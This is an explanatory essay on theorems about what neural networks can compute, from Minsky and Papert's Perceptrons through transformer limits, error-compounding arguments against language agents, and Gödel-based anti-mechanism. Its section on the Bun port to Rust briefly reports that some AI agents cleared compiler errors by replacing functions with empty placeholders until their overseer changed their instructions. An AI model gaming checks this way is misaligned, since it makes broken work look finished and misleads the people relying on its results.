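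Minsky and Papert had no theorem about perceptrons without a limit on order, only the complaint that such machines are too general to say anything interesting about. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to machines with many layers. They wrote that it was important for research to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile".

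O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". Minsky and Papert did label it a judgement, and in the same sentence they invited other researchers to refute it. But the parity and connectedness theorems do not limit a network whose hidden units may depend on the whole picture, so anyone who wanted to use the book against multilayer networks in general had to rely on that judgement.

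## How the perceptron theorems were read and what multilayer networks later did

Many people used the book against neural networks in general. Liu quotes Minsky joking in 1994 that it was "often cited but never read". IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, a popular history from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the usual account, that Minsky and Papert's critique set off the first "AI winter", a long slump in AI research. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* also blames the book for the neglect of neural networks, but it describes the theorem as a proof that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute "x OR y". A one-layer perceptron can compute OR with a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 0.5, so the article presumably meant exclusive-or.

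Much of the evidence about what happened comes from Olazaran, who travelled to the United States in 1989 to interview the researchers and the officials who had funded them. Neural networks were popular again by then, so the people he interviewed had a reason to remember events in their own favour. But several documents from the 1960s support the main points.

### The 1958 demonstration and the competition for money

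In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which was paying for Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704. The simulation was given 100 squares, each at a random position on the left or right of its field, and identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

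Telling left from right is about the easiest task for a perceptron, because the machine groups pictures by how many points of the retina they share, and a square on the left shares none with a square on the right. Olazaran points out that the same machine could not have told squares from triangles of similar size scattered over both halves of the retina. Rosenblatt acknowledged this weakness in print the same year. He later compared the journalists to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas.

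Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" but didn't seem to be getting anywhere. He said that was when he and Papert tried to work out what such machines could do. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility" behind the research and says they were also driven partly by seeing money and effort go into misleading attempts at practical applications. Both men worked at MIT on symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules and whose researchers sought money from the same agencies. These motives are a reason to be more careful with Minsky and Papert's unproved remarks, though they have no bearing on the proofs.

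### Why most groups had already left

The book came out in 1969. By then two of the three main American groups had been gone for about three years.

At Stanford University, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his students built machines called Madalines, in which several threshold units learned from examples and a fixed device, such as a majority vote, combined their answers. They wanted this second layer to learn too, but Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the learning rule that he and his student Marcian Hoff had invented for a single unit was working very well in antennas that learned to suppress jamming signals. Widrow focused on that work from about 1965, and telephone modems and echo cancellers later used the rule.

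The second group, under Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a similar machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in a 1965 book that no efficient rules existed for training every layer of such a machine. The group's funding ran out at about the same time. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members a programming language used in symbolic AI, and later built the well-known robot Shakey.

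Specialists knew that one layer was too little before Minsky and Papert said so. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the problem and noted that more layers would solve it, but that nobody knew how to teach the intermediate ones. Rosenblatt's 1962 book lists fifteen open problems. One of the two he called "most baffling" was how to separate a figure from its background, which is close to the connectedness problem. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes the view that the field fell out of favour mainly because nobody could train several layers.

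Rosenblatt did not leave, but he could not get the money he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never won a grant of that size. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared, and thought this was because he offered science rather than applications. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR in the early years, thought a large machine would have been "pointless" with the electronics of the time.

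Military research budgets then got tighter for everyone. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget limited its support to research directly relevant to a military need. Richard O'Brien, head of biological sciences at Cornell, where Rosenblatt worked, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until the amendment, after which the money "melted like summer snow". This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures, though O'Brien may have been including Rosenblatt's other projects, such as experiments on transferring memories between rats. Because the amendment and the book arrived at almost the same time, a loss of funding after 1969 is poor evidence that the book caused the loss.

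The claim that the book caused an AI winter is weaker still. Symbolic AI, the main rival to perceptrons, prospered in the years around the book's publication, and a proof about perceptrons is an unlikely reason to cut its funding. When cuts came in the 1970s, they hit robotics projects such as Shakey, and Olazaran connects them with the Lighthill report, a critical review of AI research in Britain.

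### How the book put people off

The book did not drive researchers out of the field, but it probably discouraged later work in it. Minsky had been making similar arguments for years before it was published. He wrote in 1961 that perceptrons with random connections could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts", and he argued with Rosenblatt at conferences. Early researchers confirmed to Olazaran that this criticism was doing damage by the mid-1960s, and Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Minsky may therefore have contributed to the early departures, even though they came before the book.

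Minsky himself said in a 1981 New Yorker profile that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too thorough and had left students nothing easy to prove, so ten years went by without another significant paper. He may have misjudged the book's influence, but he said this before the revival of neural networks gave him a reason to play it down.

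Paul Werbos's experience is better evidence. In the 1970s he developed a method equivalent to the one eventually used to train multilayer networks, and he proposed using it to train them. By his account, he told Minsky about it, but Minsky "was not interested in that". Olazaran concludes that Werbos was too isolated to overcome the resistance he met. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout this period, also complained of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's campaign.

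Some readers instead saw the theorems as an opportunity for further research. A review in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, *Perceptrons, An Introduction to Computational Geometry* (1972), described the subject as still quite new, with its most important discoveries just being made.

Rosenblatt's side published its main reply in 1970, written by David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt. Block pointed out that people also fail at parity and connectedness unless they count or trace. His example was the cover of Minsky and Papert's book, which shows two patterns, one connected and one not. Hardly anyone can tell which is which by looking. This is a good answer for someone who wants to model human perception, as Rosenblatt did, but not for someone who wants a useful machine. Block also argued that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the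 final structure". Perceptron researchers had studied the simplest machine first because they could prove something about it, and always meant to move on to machines with more layers and with feedback.

Widrow complained that Minsky and Papert had defined a perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything. He called their results "pretty much irrelevant" to the more sophisticated networks his group had studied. The complaint is partly unfair, since the theorems cover a very broad class of machines. Widrow was right that multilayer networks could avoid the limits they proved, but he had not managed to train every layer of one. In 1969 neither side could settle whether multilayer networks would work, because Minsky and Papert had no proof that such networks would fail and their opponents had no method for making them succeed.

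Minsky and Papert were less cautious with their funders than in the book. In a 1971 progress report for Project MAC, the MIT laboratory that housed their group, they discussed Gamba machines, which have a hidden layer of threshold units. They wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about what these machines can compute, and then that they believed such a machine could do "little more than can a low order perceptron". This belief is hard to reconcile with their own 1967 paper, which included a Gamba machine that computes parity, something no low-order perceptron can do. An official at a funding agency would probably not have known about that paper. Minsky and Papert were also interested parties, since MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* sought support for competing work on vision, robotics and language.

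### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train networks with several layers, now known as backpropagation. Earlier researchers had been stuck because the training data gave the correct output for the whole network but not for each hidden unit. When the network made a mistake, they couldn't tell which hidden units had caused it.

Threshold units made this worse. Such a unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change to a hidden weight usually has no effect on the output and gives no hint about which direction would help. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth curve. Each unit outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its weighted sum minus its threshold. A small change in any weight now makes a small change in the network's error, and calculus gives its size and direction. For each example, the procedure is:

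1. Compute the output o of every unit, layer by layer.
2. For each output unit with target t, compute an error signal (t − o) × o(1 − o). The factor o(1 − o) is proportional to the slope of the curve, and is largest when the unit is undecided between 0 and 1.
3. For each hidden unit, take the error signals of the units it feeds into, multiply each by the weight of the connection, and add them up. Then multiply the total by the hidden unit's own o(1 − o).
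4. Change every weight by a small constant times the error signal of the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit.

A hidden unit's share of the error thus depends on how strongly it influenced the units that were wrong. Networks with more layers repeat step 3 for each earlier hidden layer.

Rosenblatt had already described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, though without a theory of how well it would work. Engineers had used similar calculations in control theory in the 1960s, and Yann LeCun and David Parker independently reached much the same method at about the same time as Rumelhart's group. Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the method's first important applications, told Olazaran that the smooth curve looks like a very small change from the jump, "but mathematically it's like night to day".

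Rumelhart and colleagues presented their method as an answer to Minsky and Papert, and chose parity as one of their tests. A network with four inputs, four hidden units and one output learned to classify all sixteen patterns after seeing each one 2,825 times. This result does not contradict the parity theorem, because every hidden unit was connected to every input. The network had as many hidden units as the Gamba machine of 1967, but it learned its own weights.

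Backpropagation has no guarantee like the perceptron's convergence theorem, because it only moves downhill on the error and may get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this but reported that it rarely mattered in their experiments. In effect, they accepted a method that usually worked, whereas researchers in the 1960s had been hoping for a rule as dependable as the perceptron's.

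### The 1988 edition and what came after

In an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They argued that methods which improve a solution by small steps had always worked on easy problems and usually became impractical on larger ones, and that "virtually nothing has been proved" about which problems backpropagation could handle. They asked whether the 45,200 presentations were a good result or a bad one. They also predicted that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connectedness.

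Papert made similar points in his essay, which retells the history as a fairy tale with neural networks as Snow White and himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He wrote that the culture of AI, which wanted one mechanism to explain all intelligence, had appropriated the book "as proof that neural nets were universally bad". He said more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. This describes the theorems fairly but leaves out the "sterile" remark and the 1971 statement, both of which readers could easily take as verdicts on neural networks in general. Papert also warned that the new networks had only solved toy problems and would "scale very badly".

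Minsky and Papert could reasonably say in 1988 that nobody had shown backpropagation would work on large problems, but they had less basis for predicting that it would fail, and that prediction was wrong. Engineers have since used it to train networks with many layers and billions of weights, including today's language models. These networks have generally become more capable as they have grown. Minsky and Papert were right that learning would take an enormous number of steps, but they did not foresee how quickly computers would be able to perform each one. Minsky partly conceded this to Olazaran, saying that in the 1960s learning "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials, and that a million was now "not so bad".

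The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) still hold, and more computing power will not change that. Their judgement that adding layers would be sterile has proved thoroughly wrong. The success of large networks at other tasks does not refute their narrower conjecture that a machine with one hidden layer would need an enormous number of units to recognise connectedness.

The public belief that mathematics had shown neural networks to be a dead end was already wrong in 1969, before anyone knew how to train the networks that would discredit it. The proofs gave funders good reason to reject a proposal for a bigger perceptron with the same kind of random detectors, but no reason to reject work on training several layers, which *Perceptrons* itself called an important research problem.

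### How much time the field lost

Much of the seventeen-year delay before the success of 1986 would have happened without the book, because the obstacle was a missing training method that several capable groups had already failed to find. The book most clearly slowed progress between Werbos's proposal in the 1970s and 1986. Even then, the delay was also partly due to the strength of symbolic AI, whose leading laboratories had much better access to computers.

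Slow hardware explains less of the delay than one might expect, at least for the first demonstrations. Papert wrote that they "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and the arithmetic supports him. The parity experiment takes roughly ten million operations, which might have taken the IBM 704 used at the 1958 press event about an hour. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce English text, was far larger, with about 18,000 weights, and one of its training runs took roughly twelve hours of processor time. A computer ten times slower would have needed five days. Papert used the point to argue that the revival owed more to cultural fashion than to technology. But the explanation he was answering cited new learning algorithms as well as faster computers, and his point addresses only the computers.

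The special-purpose machines of the 1960s were less promising. Rosenblatt's first perceptron, the Mark 1, stored each adjustable weight in a motor-driven dial, and its 512 dials filled a room. He worked on perceptrons until he died in 1971, and his last project, Tobermory, was meant to recognize a mouse by its movement and squeak and name it aloud. With a better training method and a digital computer, he might have built small networks like those of 1986. But no amount of funding could have given him a network with billions of weights, because the computers and data needed to train one would not exist for decades.

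## Theorems about what language models cannot compute

Theorists have since proved limits on the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, and parity is again one of their main examples. Critics have used similar arguments to claim that AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by themselves, cannot do useful work. Most of the theorems are about a model that has to answer without writing anything down first.

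### What fits into one pass

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates all the lists in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads use information from other tokens to update each token's list. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the next token.

All positions in a layer update at the same time, so none can use a result still being computed at another. The longest chain of calculations in which each step needs the one before therefore depends on the number of layers, and is the same for ten tokens as for a million. A longer input gets more computation, but the extra work happens in parallel.

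Hahn (2019) proved two results about parity in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The stronger one is about hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the input symbols, layer by layer, so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the length of the input. In a long enough input, flipping one of the ignored symbols changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer gets one of the two inputs wrong.

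Hahn could prove only a weaker limit for soft attention, which real transformers use and which takes a weighted average over all positions. Changing one symbol out of n changes the model's output by at most a constant divided by n, so on long inputs its probabilities for "even" and "odd" become almost equal. But a model that gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% still answers correctly if it picks the likelier answer. Hahn explained that proving an equally strong limit for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

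Both results are about inputs that grow without limit. For any fixed maximum length, one can build a transformer that is always right. Hahn wrote that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations".

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then constructed a transformer that recognises parity perfectly. The trick is to turn counting into finding a position. Take the input 1 0 1 1:

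1. In the first layer, a head averages all the symbols and gets 3/4.
2. Each position carries a label for its place (1/4, 2/4, 3/4 or 4/4) and a mark for whether that place is odd or even. Only the third position's label matches the average.
3. The second layer picks out the match and reads its mark, which is "odd".

With 1,000 symbols, neighbouring labels differ by only 0.001, which is the weakness Hahn identified. Chiang and Cholak made the model confident as well as correct by using layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers and can magnify tiny differences. But such a construction only shows that suitable weights exist. On an easier task, telling whether a string starts with 1, they found that transformers can fail to generalise to longer strings, though a simple change helped.

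In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a result that covers many tasks at once. A circuit of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can do anything a transformer does in one pass, though the circuit may get wider as the input grows. Their main assumption is that the precision of each number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, to roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. This assumption fits real models well, because they usually store numbers in 16 bits or fewer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related bound by Merrill and Sabharwal, under which such a transformer can compute only what logicians can express with "for all", "for some" and "for most".

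Parity is in this class, because the Gamba machine that computes it is such a circuit. Evaluating a deeply nested logical formula, for example, is probably outside the class, and so is telling whether a network is connected, which is related to Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem. It is a conjecture that shallow threshold circuits cannot do these tasks, but most complexity theorists believe it.

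### Writing out the steps

Parity is much easier for a model that is allowed to write intermediate steps before it answers. For 1 0 1 1, it can write the running parity after each symbol (odd, odd, even, odd), and the last word is the answer. Each step is an exclusive-or of the previous word and the next symbol, which a network with a single hidden unit can compute. A longer input takes more steps, one per symbol, but the steps don't get harder.

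Writing out intermediate steps in this way is called chain of thought. It changes the class of systems, because every token the model writes goes back in as input and gives it another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power this adds:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), the gain is slight.
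- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can do anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do while reading the input once. Parity is one such task.
- If it can grow as any polynomial, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The second and third results assume a small change to the normalisation step. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* also describes work by Li and colleagues, who found that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. All of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them. Finding them was the problem that held up multilayer networks until 1986.

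Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deployed model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can in principle run any program. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so they stored the memory in a string of unlimited length. At each step the model reads the symbols at the front of its window and adds its output to the end of the string, and the window moves along by one symbol. The model sometimes has to write two symbols instead of one so that the string can grow; otherwise the system would have only as much memory as its input takes up.

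They then translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules, each giving the output for one pair of symbols, and found a single prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly. Because they had the model always choose its most likely token, it would respond to the same input in the same way each time, so a finite number of checks could prove something about computations of any length.

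Universality is easy to achieve, since a lookup table with the same 2,027 rules would also be universal. The proof also requires unlimited memory and a simple outside loop to move the context window. But it rules out the idea that language models are inherently unable to perform some computation that other computers can.

The perceptron pattern has repeated to some extent. Theorists proved a correct result about a narrow class of systems, and the result did not hold for a modest extension of that class. The main difference is how researchers treated the extension. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be sterile, and for years nobody knew how to train multilayer networks. Chain of thought was already in use when Merrill and Sabharwal published the limits they had proved, and they themselves proved what it could add.

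### The claim that agents cannot work

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin argued that the limits apply to agents too. Their argument starts from the number of arithmetic operations a model performs in one pass, which is about N² × d for an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. They found that a small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the question is easy or hard. A 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns shows that, for any time limit, some problems take longer to solve. Sikka and Sikka concluded that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

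The theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns is correct, but N² × d is the amount of computation available for a single token. A model that writes a thousand tokens gets a thousand passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a polynomial number of passes is enough for any task that takes n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models can exceed the limit. The first is that the basic operation still has the same complexity. But passes add up, just as someone who can only add single digits can still add long numbers on paper. The second is that models have too small a token budget for many complex tasks. That is a real constraint, but it depends on how many tokens the user is willing to pay for and does not follow from the theorem.

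One of their own examples also fails. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. But a prompt that states the problem has to contain 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³, and even a single pass has enough operations. A single pass lacks a long chain of dependent steps, but their argument does not measure that.

Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucinate" unusually broadly, to include cases where the model answers correctly but did not carry out the task properly. Their theorem is therefore consistent with a model that "hallucinates" on every question but never gives a wrong answer.

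They add that agents cannot in general check one another's work. They calculate that an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. That number assumes the agent tries every route, which good programs avoid.

Sikka and Sikka concede in the paper that several models working together can do more than a single model, and they mention combining models with other software as a remedy. The headline of Landymore's Futurism article, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, reflected little of this. The headline writer was only partly to blame, because Sikka and Sikka had included agents in the statement of the theorem.

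### The claim that errors compound

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a shorter argument. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, wrote that language models which produce one token after another "are doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

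(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a 1,000-token answer has no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. LeCun added that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three premises behind it: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledged the independence premise in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, calling it "a very strong assumption". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, by September 2025 he was also stating it on his slides, where he still called the problem unfixable.

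The assumption that errors are independent fails if they are concentrated in a few places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of "key tokens" determines whether a long text is coherent. If only ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer could ruin it, and each had a 1% chance of doing so, the answer would be unharmed about 90% of the time.

The premise that errors are never corrected probably matters more. Suppose that at each step, correct work has a 1% chance of going wrong, and work that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of being corrected. In the long run, the work is correct 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, and this figure does not fall as the work gets longer. Setting the chance of correction to zero gives LeCun's formula.

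LeCun defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the correct set, which happens only if no continuation could make the answer acceptable. If the reader accepts a mistake followed by a correction, most mistakes don't count toward e. The 1% figure therefore can't come from counting how often a model makes mistakes.

The worry still has some basis, because models learn to continue text written by people, but in use they continue their own text, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the effect in earlier language models and found that the percentage of extra errors it caused grew almost in proportion to the length of the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) develops a more careful version of the argument, which counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer. For code, the distance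 from the reference answer can be the number of failed tests.

Engineers have applied the same reasoning to whole workflows. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time and nobody corrects errors, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time. In Jacobs's *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, the systems engineer Utkarsh Kanwat uses a similar argument to doubt that agents would transform the workforce in 2025. His forecast was more modest than LeCun's claim because it covered only one year, and he based it on experience with more than a dozen production systems.

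### The port of Bun

A large software project from May 2026 is a good test of both arguments. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Anthropic's Claude to translate the toolkit's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

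The agents wrote 690 million tokens. If these had formed one long answer, LeCun's formula would give an even chance of success only if e, the chance of an error at each token, were about one in a billion. The agents made mistakes far more often than that. At one stage the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors.

Those errors did not ruin the project because the process was built around correcting them. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and two others looked for bugs. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then applied the fixes. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23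 in two days, and Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. The line contained a kind of check that Rust deletes from the finished version of a program, along with any work done inside it. This check included a necessary update, so the code worked in the version that developers use for debugging but failed in the finished one.

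Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so there is reason to be careful with the account. But Anthropic relies on the result. Its coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found convincing evidence of this in his own installation.

The port shows that errors need not accumulate in long agent work and that agents can do functional work. But it was a favourable case. The old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, the tests already existed, and Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When some of them removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, he changed their instructions. An agent writing a legal strategy or planning a research programme has no compiler to detect its mistakes, so the compounding argument may be closer to the truth for that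 kind of work.

### Which limits still bind

The one-pass limits still apply whenever a model has to answer immediately. If a developer turns off written reasoning to save time or money, the theorems describe the resulting system fairly well, and it will probably struggle with long serial calculations.

If P ≠ NP, a model using chain of thought cannot solve the worst cases of many scheduling and routing problems in a polynomial number of written steps. Some answers are also too long to write out. Sikka and Sikka cite research by Apple in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that can run code can instead write a short program that prints them. These limits apply to every computer and to people, so they are no reason to think that language models in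 particular will stay weak.

LeCun's wider case against language models doesn't depend on the compounding formula. He told an audience at Brown University (2026) that counting on them to reach human-level intelligence was "complete BS", and he argues that AI has to learn from video and other sensory data.

A theorem about whole systems would have to cover models with memory, tools and repeated checks. The work by Schuurmans and colleagues suggests that computability theory alone will not produce such a theorem, because a language model with unlimited memory can run any program. A limit specific to these systems would need another basis, such as a proof that no feasible amount of training produces the necessary weights.

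An experiment could also provide evidence of a limit. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length when a strict checker is available, and testing whether LeCun's formula or a model with recovery fits the results better. A demanding version would give agents the same tools and memory on tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 equally hard steps, including tasks without ready-made tests. If success kept falling as (1 − e)ⁿ, and neither more checking nor newer models reduced e, that would be good reason to think that compounding errors limit the whole system.

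## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

A language model with unlimited memory can run any program, so a mathematical limit on what it can compute would apply to every computer. Lucas and Penrose thought that Gödel had found such a limit and that it does not apply to people. A machine that proves statements of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, a true statement that the system does not prove. People can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so for any such machine, people can apparently do something that it can't.

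Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, traces the idea to the logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1941 that people could always prove a theorem that a given machine does not prove, and said he had thought of this in 1924. But Post rejected as invalid the conclusion that "man is not a machine." He wrote that it follows only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can. Much of the later debate is about the difference between those two conclusions.

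### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel gave his own view in a lecture in 1951. His conclusion, which Avron criticises, was that at least one of two things must be true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine".
- There are problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions that people can never settle by any proof they can conceive.

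Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that the debate concerns only what an idealised mind, free of the limitations and defects of actual people, could prove in principle.

If everything a mind can prove is true, and some machine proves exactly the same statements, then by Gödel's theorem there is a true sentence that neither can prove. The mind can therefore never settle whether that sentence is true.

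Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that people can in principle settle every mathematical question, but he did not claim to have proved either. He pointed out that people contradict themselves if they say of some set of axioms, "I perceive that these are all correct, and they contain all of my mathematics", because anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which cannot be proved from the axioms. But a finite rule might produce exactly what people can prove without anybody being able to recognise that the rule is correct. People could then mistake their ignorance of how their own minds work for a sign that their minds are inexhaustible.

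Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". As Avron objects, this assumes that "everything people can prove" refers to a definite set of statements. Gödel also expected a proof that minds surpass machines to follow once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. His lecture did not appear in print until 1995, so Lucas published his argument and Penrose published both of his before most readers could see that Gödel had carefully stopped short of their conclusion.

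### Lucas's argument

Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, claimed much more. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (Lucas, 2003), he recalls that he wrote his original paper in the wake of a 1950 article by Turing and meant to show that minds are not Turing machines. The argument in Lucas (1961), *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has six steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Someone with enough paper could write these down as axioms and rules, so the statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
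2. Any adequate model of the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because people can.
3. So if the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person can see that this sentence is true.
5. The machine is therefore not an adequate model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to every other machine, so no machine is an adequate model.

Adding a machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms does not remove the limitation, because this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A machine that keeps adding such sentences by rule also has a Gödel sentence of its own.

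The argument fails at step 4. Gödel proved only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this "if … then" statement too, so it gives the person no advantage. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know this about the standard axioms of arithmetic. But a system that matched a whole human mind would probably be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell just by looking whether it contained a contradiction.

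Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers that was still unproved in 2018, to show how much step 4 requires. If the hypothesis is added to the standard axioms of arithmetic, the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could see that the system was consistent would have settled the hypothesis. An idealised mind might be able to do this. But assuming that it can tell whether any given system is consistent amounts to assuming that it is not a machine, because a machine with that ability could solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

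Lucas saw that he needed to know the system was consistent, and admitted that "there is no absolute proof of this". He argued informally that people have reason to believe in their own consistency because thought would be impossible if they did not assume it, because they refuse to assert just anything, and because they can resolve to withdraw any contradiction they find. These are good reasons to think that people are broadly rational, but they do not show that everything a person could ever prove is free of contradiction. Lucas allowed that even arithmetic might contain an undetected inconsistency.

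Even if the argument succeeded, it would imply little about what AI can do. Lucas accepted that engineers might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. He alleged that each machine would fail on a single peculiar question, which he called "niggling". If a very complicated system of valves and relays began to act in ways that nobody could predict from its parts, he would say that its builders had created a mind, and would no longer call it a machine. This exemption probably would not cover a program on a digital computer, because such a program corresponds to a formal system however complicated it is.

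### Fallible machines

Turing answered this kind of argument before Lucas published it. In a February 1947 lecture, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Gödel's theorem limits only machines that never contradict themselves. Mathematicians guess and make mistakes, and the theorem may not apply to a machine that does the same.

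In 1950 Turing added that people also get some questions wrong, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replied that outwitting machines one at a time is enough, because anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine. This is a fair answer to Turing's second point, but it does not address his point about human mistakes.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed both lines of criticism. Ernest Nagel and James Newman had drawn a lesson similar to Lucas's in a popular book on Gödel, and Krajewski recounts that in 1960 Putnam called that lesson "a misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". Putnam objected that a person can prove only the "if … then" statement, which the machine can prove too. He also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent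 machine can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence.

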